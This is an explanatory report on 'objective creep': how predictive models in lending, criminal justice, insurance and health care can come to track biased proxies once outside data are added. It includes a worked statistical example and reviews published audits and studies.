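# Objective creep when AI systems gain access to data from other domains

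## What objective creep is and how to recognise it

Address publishers in Austria sell people's addresses for postal advertising. For years, the credit reference agency CRIF used such addresses in its credit scores. In September 2026, the privacy group noyb reported in *Supreme Court* (2026) that Austria's highest court had barred credit agencies from collecting data that a publisher holds for marketing.

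Objective creep is a change in what a system effectively optimises after it gains data from another domain, while its stated purpose stays the same. Such outside data come from another sector or were collected for a purpose other than the one the system serves. For example, a credit score might come to track the kind of street a person lives on, while its operator still sells it as a measure of ability to repay and perhaps reports better test results.

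The term "objective creep" has no settled use, and most of the research on it appears under other names. Statisticians write about label bias, a systematic gap between the outcome a model learns to predict and the outcome its makers care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, lists several closely related terms, including label choice bias, omitted payoffs bias and target variable bias. Scholars of technology and law write about function creep, the spread of a system or dataset to new uses. In European data protection law, the principle of purpose limitation bars organisations from using personal data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. This is one example of a data boundary, meaning any legal, organisational or technical limit on which data a system may use. Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, a related view in the philosophy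 of privacy, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information.

These literatures overlap less than one might expect, because a lender can get a better prediction by breaking the purpose rule, and following the rule strictly doesn't prevent a worse one.

### Features, labels and what a model is for

A predictive model learns from past examples. Google's *Supervised Learning*, an introductory course page, illustrates this with a weather model. Each example has features, the values the model uses to predict (temperature, humidity, cloud cover), and a label, the right answer (how much rain fell). During training, the model makes a prediction for an example and the training program compares it with the label. The difference, called the loss, determines how the model's internal numbers change. If the model predicted 1.15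 inches of rain and 0.75 fell, the adjustment moves its prediction closer to 0.75. After many examples, the model arrives at the rule that predicts the labels best on average. Engineers then test it on other examples, giving it only the features.

Researchers can add or remove a single feature, such as the time of day, and see whether the model's predictions improve. Adding outside data to a model usually means adding features, so the most direct evidence on objective creep comes from training the model once with the outside data and once without it.

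A model's measured objective is the number engineers use to train or judge it. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives 0.7 to 0.8 as typical for models in use. At that level, the model ranks the negative case higher in two or three of every ten such pairs.

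An AUC measures how well a model predicts a particular label. In rain forecasting, the label is what the forecaster wants to know, but in predictions about people it usually differs from the intended outcome, which is what the system is supposed to find or achieve, such as medical need or future offending. Often nobody records the intended outcome, so developers train on a proxy label, a recorded outcome that takes its place. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the two standard examples of arrest as a proxy for crime and medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, adds hiring tools, whose evaluators often use past hiring decisions because success in a job is hard to measure, and a British welfare-fraud model. Fraud depends on intent,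 which claim forms don't record, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy, which groups honest mistakes with fraud.

The textbook chapter calls such a label a "target of convenience", but convenience is only part of the reason people use one. Some intended outcomes have several parts that no single label covers. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of child welfare screening, where officials may want to reduce both immediate danger and the long-term risk of neglect. Other outcomes can be observed only if an earlier decision went a certain way. If a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

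Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if a proxy label differs from the intended outcome only by random, independent error, extra data will generally still improve predictions of the intended outcome. Label bias is a systematic difference between the two. For example, police make more arrests where there are more police, so two people who behave the same way can have different arrest records. Under label bias, adding a feature can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this must happen under a certain condition.

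### Learned shifts and chosen shifts

In a learned shift, the stated target stays the same, but outside data lead the model to track something else. An example is a risk tool trained on arrests that receives neighbourhood data and begins to rank people partly by how heavily the police patrol their streets. In a chosen shift, the operator adopts a new target because outside data have made it measurable, as when an insurer that used to base prices on the risk of a claim starts to base them also on how likely the customer is to stay.

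The insurance example has a real counterpart in Britain. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *General insurance pricing practices*, most firms in the regulator's sample based the price of home and motor cover on expected claims, their own costs and a margin set for each consumer. The regulator found that this margin took account of how likely the customer was to renew and to buy add-ons, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2019). Some firms gradually raised the price for people who renewed year after year, according to the regulator's *Technical Annex* (2025). So insurers were pricing something besides risk. The example is a full chosen shift only if data from outside insurance made that possible.

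The remedy depends on whether the shift was learned or chosen. An operator who discovers a learned shift has reason to correct it, by dropping a feature or finding a better label. Better statistics will not persuade an operator to reverse a shift it chose, because it is getting what it wanted.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a system's target is a poor measure of the intended goal or the goal itself is the problem. The textbook chapter discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, and so underrated the needs of Black patients. The usual account is that the developers mistakenly took cost for a fair stand-in for need. The chapter points out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the label fitted the goal very well and the goal was the problem. A tool that predicted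 costs from its first day has a badly chosen target, but that alone is not objective creep, which requires a change that follows the arrival of new data.

### Function creep

Function creep is an older and much more common term than objective creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications used the term each year, but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself. He starts from the everyday sense, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes, and then defines function creep more strictly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Each step seems to continue what the system already does, and by the time anyone objects, the system is doing something different in kind.

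Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, gives a simple example of function creep. A company installs a system to control who may enter its grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing face masks. The use has changed, though the face recognition model may be exactly the same. In objective creep, the announced use stays the same while what the model tracks changes. Both can occur in one case. When an address from an advertising file is used in a credit score, the file has certainly undergone function creep, but establishing whether the score has undergone objective creep requires measurement.

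Kornweitz argues that function creep is normal for these systems because they are built for repurposing, whereas most writers treat it as an exception that good design or regular review could prevent. He thinks that calling new uses "creep" flatters the people who claim to be in control. He is also sceptical of purpose limitation, because it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies can override the principle on grounds of national security. He seems right that the systems are built to be flexible, which is a reason to expect pressure on any data boundary. But he also stretches the term to cover uses that never happen. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would think they were supplying data to American agencies, although the programme said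 that Palantir had no access to personal data. The danger to those workers was real, but a concept that wide leaves an investigator with nothing to measure.

### The three-part test

A suspected case of objective creep counts as demonstrated only if the system used outside data, the measured objective improved because of that data, and someone has shown a shift away from the intended outcome.

Outsiders can often use court records, official inquiries or requests for personal data to find out whether a system used outside data. More than 2,400 people asked CRIF for their files, and the campaign group noyb used the replies to identify three address publishers as the agency's main source of addresses (*Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, 2025). Noyb also concluded that most people's scores rest mainly on address data, but this is its interpretation of the results, since it could not run the scoring model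 without the addresses.

The question about improvement is hard to answer because someone has to train the model twice, with and without the outside data, keep everything else the same, and test both versions on the same people. Normally only the operator can do this, and an operator has little reason to publish the figures. A simple before-and-after comparison is not enough, because companies tend to change their methods and their data together. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study by the American nonprofit FinRegLab, measures the two effects separately. Its starting point, a conventional statistical model built on credit bureau records, had an AUC of 0.8653. Adding bank-account data raised the figure by 0.0029, while switching to machine learning without new data raised it by 0.0178, about six times as much. Anyone who compared only the old model with a new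 one that had both changes would have found a gain of 0.0201 and might have credited all of it to the data.

Showing a shift is harder still. A rising AUC cannot show it, because AUC rises both when a model gets better at its purpose and when it gets better at predicting a misleading proxy. An investigator needs some measure of the intended outcome, but if a good one had been available, the developers could have trained the model on it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the intended outcome for a small part of the population or, where that is impossible, simulating it under a range of assumptions. They used simulation for crime, so their result there depends on assumptions about who offends.

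Coston offers an indirect check that needs no record of the intended outcome. The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable proxies, such as grades and employment after graduation for a university admissions model, and one thing the model should not predict, such as race. The test calibrates the model's scores to each outcome and then compares the average losses. The model passes only if its loss on the forbidden target is reliably higher than its loss on every acceptable proxy. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid passing a bad model and may fail a good one. To learn anything about creep, an evaluator would also have to run the test on versions of the model with and without the outside data.

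Few cases therefore get a yes to all three questions. The others may still involve a shift that nobody could observe, so the later sections, which apply the test to each case, do not treat a lack of evidence for a shift as evidence that none happened.

### The case for outside data

Many researchers regard outside data mainly as a remedy, and in lending they have good evidence for this view. Decisions based on few facts treat different people as if they were alike. In the textbook chapter's example, a skilled driver pays a high premium because other owners of red sports cars have accidents. An insurer that knew how this driver drives could charge less. Lenders face a similar lack of information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that American credit scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups, chiefly because their credit files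 contain so little. They estimate that equally precise scores for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approval rates. This evidence suggests that a strict data boundary also harms people, specifically those about whom the permitted data reveal least.

The largest gains come from Peru. In *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?*, Lee, Yang and Anderson (2026) worked with a company that owned both shops and a credit card business to build a credit score from customers' purchases. According to Rice Business' summary of the study, *How Shopping Data Could Reshape the Credit Score System*, 38% of the 46,039 card applicants in the sample had no credit history. In simulated decisions, the approval rate for that group rose from 15.5% to 47.8% when the lender kept a fixed score threshold, and from 15.6% to 31.3% when it aimed at a fixed default rate. When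 the lender instead kept the number of approvals constant, defaults among first-time borrowers fell from 4.74% to 3.31%. Applicants with a credit history gained little or nothing.

In the United States, *Invisible Primes* found that a lending platform using education and employment data approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. Access to credit also improved these borrowers' later finances. A conference presentation by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael shows that one of the paper's three authors worked at the online lender Upstart. Zhao and Cochran found smaller benefits: at a cautious risk threshold, adding bank-account data to the conventional model raised its approval rate by half a percentage point, from 65.18%. Their study, supported by JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, may understate the benefits because its sample contained few people with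 thin credit files, the group most likely to gain.

On these results, the answer to the first two questions of the test is yes, and there is no sign of a shift. Part of the reason is that the label is close to what a lender wants to know, which is who will repay. The records show who did, at least among people who got a loan and over the six or twelve months that these studies followed them. Arrests are a much poorer record of crime, and spending is a much poorer record of illness. Outside data can make a decision more accurate and fairer to people with thin records, but they can also mislead, and the first thing to check is the gap between the label and the intended outcome.

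## Theory: when more data makes a model worse at its purpose

People who build predictive models are usually told to include every available feature, because useful features improve the predictions and training gives the rest little or no weight. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach. The reasoning is correct for the label the model learns to predict, but it can fail for an intended outcome that differs from the label, and they worked out exactly when this happens.

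### The theorem and its corollary

Y is the intended outcome, such as future offending, and Y′ is the proxy label, such as future arrest. X is the set of features a model already has, and Z is the new data. The theorem compares two models trained on the proxy label. The small model predicts S = E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy label among people who share the same X. The large model predicts L = E[Y′ | X, Z], the average among people who share both X and Z. Both are ideal models with unlimited training data, so none of the results that follow come from overfitting, in which a model with many features learns chance patterns in a small sample.

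Theorem 1 holds for any Y and Y′ with finite variance:

E[(L − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2·E[Cov(L, Y | X)]

The left side is the change in average squared error on the intended outcome from adding Z to the model. A positive value means the new data made the model worse at its purpose. On the right, the first term minus the second is how much Z reduces squared error on the proxy label, which is never negative. The last term depends on how much the large model's predictions vary with the intended outcome among people with the same X.

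So the improvement on the proxy label counts as a loss in the formula. The large model improves on the small one by giving different scores to people whom the small model treated alike. If those new differences follow real differences in the intended outcome, the last term makes up for the loss. Otherwise they are extra error, and a bigger improvement in the engineers' tests means a bigger loss.

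Corollary 1 turns this into a condition on the feature itself. Suppose Z is a single feature and the large model is linear in it, so that L = f(X) + cZ, where f can be any function of the old features and c is a fixed number other than zero. Then, provided Z changes the predictions at all, the large model is worse at predicting the intended outcome whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0, or sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

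A feature should be left out if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy label but has either the opposite correlation or no correlation with the intended outcome.

The linearity assumption means that one more unit of Z changes the prediction by the same amount for everyone. It holds when the proxy label and all the features are jointly normal. It fails if, for example, neighbourhood raises predicted risk for young people but doesn't change it for older people. Theorem 1 still applies in that case, but the sign of one correlation is no longer enough, so an analyst has to examine the model's predictions as a whole.

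A feature makes the large model worse if its covariances with the proxy label and the intended outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. Under linearity, the reduction in error on the proxy label equals c²·E[Var(Z | X)], the last term of the theorem equals 2c·E[Cov(Y, Z | X)], and c·E[Var(Z | X)] equals E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]. So if a feature has a positive covariance with the proxy label, the large model is worse exactly when the feature's covariance with the intended outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy.

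In their preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a short proof of the converse, that extra data still helps when the label's error is purely random. They take Y′ = Y + N, where the noise N is independent of every feature. The noise has the same average for everyone, so it shifts both models' predictions by the same constant. Apart from that constant, the large model remains the best available predictor of Y. The proof applies if clerks mistype case totals at random, but not if they make larger mistakes in one district and the new feature is the district.

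### The arrest example

The paper's main example is a tool that is trained to predict future arrests and helps American judges decide whom to detain before trial. The developers have data on each person's past arrests and perhaps their neighbourhood, which is a proxy for the level of police enforcement there. Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that policing matters. One found that concentrating police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The other used mobile phone movements to measure actual speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods.

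Suppose that two people, one from a heavily policed area and one from a lightly policed area, have the same number of past arrests, and that where people live doesn't affect how they behave.

1. In the heavily policed area, each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest.
2. It therefore takes fewer offences to build up the same record, so the person from that area has probably offended less.
3. Past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, so this person will probably offend less in future as well.
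4. The police will still patrol the area heavily, and this person is more likely to be arrested again.

A model trained on arrests learns the fourth point and gives the person from the heavily policed area a higher score, even though the third point implies a lower one. Statisticians call the arrest record a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are policing and past offending. These causes are unrelated in the whole population but negatively related among people with the same record, because heavier policing can produce the same record from less offending.

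The figures that follow are calculations made here from the equations in the appendix to the preprint, and the paper itself does not print them. Every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. The other three links (neighbourhood to arrests, behaviour to arrests, and past behaviour to future behaviour) all have a strength of 0.4. To get the covariance of two variables, multiply the strengths along each path that connects them and add up the paths, leaving out any path that runs through a collider:

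- Neighbourhood and arrests, past or future: 0.4
- Neighbourhood and future behaviour: 0
- Past arrests and future behaviour: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Past arrests and future arrests: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.224

The small model multiplies past arrests by 0.224 to get its prediction. Its squared error is 1 − 0.224² = 0.950 on future arrests and 1 − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 + 0.224² = 0.978 on future behaviour.

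For the large model, the formula for a regression with two features gives past arrests a weight of (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076 and neighbourhood a weight of (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370. The variance of its predictions is 0.165, so its squared error on future arrests is 1 − 0.165 = 0.835. The covariance of its predictions with future behaviour is 0.076 × 0.16 = 0.012, so its squared error on future behaviour is 1 − 2 × 0.012 + 0.165, which is 1.140 when calculated from unrounded values.

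| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on future arrests | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Squared error on future behaviour | 0.978 | 1.140 |
| Correlation with future behaviour | 0.16 | 0.03 |

These numbers agree with Theorem 1. Error on behaviour rises by 0.162. Of this increase, 0.115 is the improvement on arrests. The remaining 0.047 comes from the last term, because neighbourhood and future behaviour have a covariance of −0.064 among people with the same arrest record.

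The large model does worse on squared error than a model that gave everyone the average score, which would have an error of 1. Part of the problem is that the large model's scores are too spread out, and shrinking them all towards the average would bring the error down to just under 1. But shrinking wouldn't change the ranking, which is nearly useless with a correlation of 0.03.

Suppose both people in the comparison have an arrest record one unit above average, but one comes from an area where policing is one unit above average and the other from an area where it is one unit below. The small model gives each of them a score of 0.224. The large model gives 0.446 to the person from the heavily policed area and −0.293 to the other, although the first person's expected level of future offending is lower (0.114, compared with 0.267).

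Neighbourhood slightly improves the prediction of behaviour here. The best possible prediction from past arrests alone has an error of 0.974. Adding neighbourhood, which gets a weight of −0.076, lowers the error to 0.970. Training on arrests instead of behaviour gives neighbourhood a weight of +0.370, which is why Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard prefer to keep the feature and model how arrests come about (*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, 2024).

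The result weakens if neighbourhood also affects behaviour. With the other links held at 0.4, the correlation between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, becomes positive when that effect reaches about 0.09. The large model, which adds neighbourhood, ranks people better than the small one only when the effect is at least about 0.28. In this example, it predicts behaviour with lower squared error only when the effect is at least about 0.38, almost as strong as neighbourhood's effect on arrests.

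### Value of information in causal influence diagrams

Decision theory explains why a model can't be expected to ignore such data. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies agents, which it defines as any systems that choose an action to maximise a number called utility. It represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link the agent's decision, its utility and other facts about the world. An arrow into the decision marks something the agent observes before acting. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions.

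Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. An observation is material if V* falls when someone deletes the arrow from that observation to the decision. A variable that the agent does not yet observe has value of information if it would be material once someone added the arrow:

V*(without the observation) < V*(with the observation)

Every best policy therefore depends on a material observation. If one of them gave the same decisions whatever the observation was, the agent could follow it without the observation. Deleting the arrow would then not reduce the agent's best achievable performance, so the observation would not be material. An operator who supplies valuable data and then trains the system as well as possible is in effect asking for decisions that depend on those data.

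In the arrest example, the decision is the risk score and the utility is minus the squared error on future arrests. Adding neighbourhood raises the best attainable utility, V*, from −0.950 to −0.835, so the best score must depend on neighbourhood. If the utility were minus the squared error on behaviour, V* would also rise, from −0.974 to −0.970, but the best score would use neighbourhood with the opposite sign. Extra information never lowers V* for the utility that the agent maximises. It does harm here because training selects the policy for predicting arrests, while the judge needs to predict behaviour.

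An analyst can often rule out value of information from a diagram's arrows alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with a single decision, a variable can have value exactly when it is still connected to the utility (not d-separated from it) given the decision and everything else the agent observes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this kind of test to diagrams with several decisions.

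The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these, so only the school is useful for prediction. The predictor can also have what the paper calls a response incentive on race, which means that every best policy gives different predictions if a student's race changes. This can happen even though race is not an input, because race affects which school the student attends.

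If the university removes the school from the inputs, this incentive disappears. But race itself now has value of information, which it lacked while the school was an input. If another feature that correlates with race later enters the data, the best policy may well depend on it. Removing one feature can thus make its substitutes more valuable, which suggests that operators should closely watch which features are added next.

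The paper acknowledges two limits of these diagrams. They show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and the analyst has to know which variables affect which. Working that out is often the hardest part when the data comes from another sector.

### Why an operator chooses a new target

The same argument about the value of information explains why an operator gains from a chosen shift. If utility is profit, new data can't reduce the profit a firm can reach, because the firm could always carry on as before. If the most profitable use of the data is to aim at something the firm could not previously measure, the firm has a reason to change targets. The argument doesn't guarantee that customers gain.

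Suppose an insurer has two customers, each with expected claims of £300. One would leave at any price above £330 and the other at any price above £350. If the insurer can't tell them apart, its best single price is £330, which earns £60, since at £350 it would keep only one customer and earn £50. If it buys data that show which customer would stay at £350, it can charge £330 and £350 and earn £80. One customer then pays £20 more for the same risk. The insurer's estimate of that risk hasn't changed, so a test of how well it predicts claims would not detect the change in pricing.

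*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), later published as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), models a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time. The user slowly learns from experience which products are good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults don't show for a while. At first neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. The platform then finds out from data on the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar users, but the user doesn't realise that the platform knows.

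The outcome depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, selling glossy products earns little, so the platform mostly steers the user towards better ones, and both gain. If it lasts, the platform offers glossy products first, and its profit rises while the user ends up worse off than before the platform had the data. A larger range of products then harms the user further, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

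This is a mathematical model, with no measurements of real platforms, and the harm in it depends on assuming that users never catch on. It also doesn't distinguish between a platform's own records and data from another sector. It is useful here because it implies that new data is most likely to lead an operator to act against its customers' interests when those customers are slow to discover they have chosen badly. Insurance that people renew automatically seems to fit that condition better than groceries do.

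If the operator's aims differ from the public's, a regulator may want to limit inputs even when they are accurate. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) analyses a regulator who controls the data while someone else designs the algorithm to be as accurate as possible. In one example, an input gives the right decision for every member of one group and for 60% of the other. Adding it cuts the error rate from 50% for both groups to 0% for the first and 40% for the second. A regulator who cared only about equality between the groups would ban the input.

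That ban would leave both groups with worse decisions. Liang and colleagues also show that the regulator can do better by making the input less precise for the favoured group, so that both groups have an error rate of 40%. In general, if the regulator may use group identity and another input would change some decisions for the worse-off group, banning that input is worse than limiting it in this way. Their model assumes that the algorithm's designer knows how the features relate to the true outcome, so it covers conflicting aims but not label bias.

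### A correlation with something nobody recorded

To apply Corollary 1, an analyst needs the signs of two correlations. The first is between the new feature and the proxy label, and the analyst can compute it from the data. The second involves the intended outcome, which is not recorded, so the analyst cannot compute it directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to include a feature "often rests on unverifiable assumptions".

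Their own test illustrates the difficulty. It used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The small model used each person's age and number of past arrests, and the large one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The researchers simulated who reoffended, and set the relationship between district and offending themselves; the data could not show which setting was correct. The small model had the higher AUC for offending when they made this relationship negative, given age and past arrests, but the large model did when they made it sufficiently positive.

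General knowledge about police bias isn't enough to determine the direction of the error in arrest records either. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) compared arrest rates for violent crimes and found large differences between places and types of offence. For assault and robbery, arrest rates were generally higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. One possible explanation in the paper is that police put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims. An analyst who assumed that arrest records always overstate offending by Black people would get the direction of the error wrong for these crimes.

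Sometimes researchers can measure the intended outcome, as in the health-care data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed. Mikhaeil and colleagues used an American health survey that recorded whether people had a diabetes diagnosis and also measured their blood sugar. By one estimate, 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In a model trained on diagnoses, adding insurance status worsened predictions of who actually had diabetes. The model underestimated the risk for everyone, and more so for the uninsured. The harm could be observed in this case, but the same researchers consider the true rate of crime impossible to establish.

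Even an analyst who accepts the theorem may not know which features to drop. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, make this criticism of the earlier result, which Goel co-wrote, and propose choosing features by relevance. They worked with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the true outcome, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's. One model used 396 measures that the officers considered important, such as grades and work experience. Another added embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the full text of the application.

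The model with more inputs predicted the biased label better and the true score worse. Theorem 1 explains this result if the 396 measures capture nearly everything the officers respond to. In that case, the embeddings have no correlation with the true score after accounting for those measures, so the last term in the theorem is zero and the whole improvement on the biased label becomes extra error on the true score.

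Isley and colleagues also derive how much of the bias in its labels a model learns. If the bias depends only on gender, the share the model learns depends on how clearly the inputs reveal gender. Changing the names, pronouns and similar cues in an application moved the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91, so a model trained on the embeddings reproduced about nine tenths of any gap in the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several datasets. Label bias harmed fairness more where other features strongly indicated a person's group, and removing those features could reduce the harm. On two datasets where the features only weakly indicated group, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference.

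The admissions experiment demonstrates the effect cleanly, but the researchers added the bias themselves, and all the inputs came from the same application files. Dropping irrelevant features also can't remove a bias that works through a relevant one. The officers' list includes degree subject, and when the simulated bias favoured applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

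Sensitive features should not always be left out, either. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a tool that predicts colorectal cancer partly from patients' reported family history, the quality of which differs by race. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants among those the tool marked as high risk. The problem was in the family history feature, while the label, a cancer diagnosis, was a much closer measure of what doctors wanted to know than an arrest is of whether someone committed a crime.

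## Comparisons of models with and without outside data

Health care is a good place to test the theory because hospitals record both the proxy (spending on each patient, in billing records) and something close to the intended outcome (how ill the patient was, in medical records). A researcher can train a model to predict spending and then check whether it picks out the sickest people.

### Care management programmes

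Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The tool predicted patients' costs and underrated the needs of Black patients.

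At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone else in the top 45%. The tool used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

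Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney results, and at the score where patients qualified automatically, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

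The explanation is that Black patients receive less care than White patients with equal needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. All of them had insurance, but the paper cites transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination as possible reasons for the difference. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill near the threshold. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

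Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The researchers then trained three of their own models, which differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in a part of the sample held back for testing.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
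|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper describes the models' performance on the three outcomes as "notably similar". That seems generous, since the group chosen by the health-trained model had about 40% more chronic conditions than the group chosen by the cost-trained one. But an engineer who looked only at avoidable costs would see almost no difference between those two models, although one selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the other.

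The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This change reduced this measure of bias by 84%, to 7,758 excess conditions, without any new restriction on data.

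The audit is strong evidence of label bias in a deployed system, but it is not proof that extra data corrupts a model, though some people cite it as such. Claims records are outside data in a tool that allocates care, because they exist so that hospitals get paid. However, the audit describes no earlier version of the tool that worked without them, and the researchers never removed any inputs.

In 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data that Obermeyer's team had released to compare two models trained to predict patients' spending in the next year. The large model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The small model used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The small model found more of these high-need patients at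 every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

Past spending could mislead a model here. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one spent more last year because she lives near a specialist and can take time off work. She will probably spend more next year too, so her past spending helps predict her future spending, but it is weak evidence of her need for extra care. Features like this do harm, according to the theorem in the previous section.

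Of the comparisons in this area, this one comes closest to a yes on all three questions of the test, but it has several weaknesses. It uses synthetic patient records, which Obermeyer's team released to protect privacy. These imitate the statistical patterns of the real records but may have lost some of the finer patterns that separate a model with 128 predictors from one with 150. The large model also differs from the deployed tool because it includes race. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed spending and demographics together, so their result doesn't show how much of the harm came from spending, the only outside data they removed. The article reports which patients the models selected but not how much better the large model predicted spending. It presumably predicted spending better, since extra inputs rarely make a model worse at predicting its own label in a dataset this large.

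A count of diagnosed diseases is itself an imperfect record of need because it misses undiagnosed illness. If people who get less care also have more undiagnosed illness, the real shift would be larger than the measured one. Repeating the comparison on the original hospital records would answer most of these objections.

### Social data in hospital predictions

Hospitals and insurers have also begun to add data from well outside health care. Some use census figures on poverty and education, and some insurers get information on their members' income and wealth from credit reporting agencies. In most published comparisons, these data have improved predictions of illness little or not at all, although it was reasonable to expect an improvement because poverty and bad housing make people ill.

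*Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions* (Obuobi, Chua and colleagues, 2021) covers 37,105 admissions to the University of Chicago's hospital between 2014 and 2016. American hospitals lose some Medicare payments if too many patients return within 30 days, so they want to know who is likely to come back. A common tool, the HOSPITAL score, adds up points for clinical facts such as blood sodium, length of stay and number of admissions in the past year. The researchers combined it with the local rate of violent crime and 15 measures of the patient's neighbourhood, including poverty, crowding and car ownership.

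The clinical score alone had an AUC of 0.735, and the version with social data had 0.713. Two other indices of neighbourhood hardship didn't improve the score either. The researchers conclude that the clinical score already reflects the effects of poverty, because poorer patients arrive sicker and have been in hospital more often.

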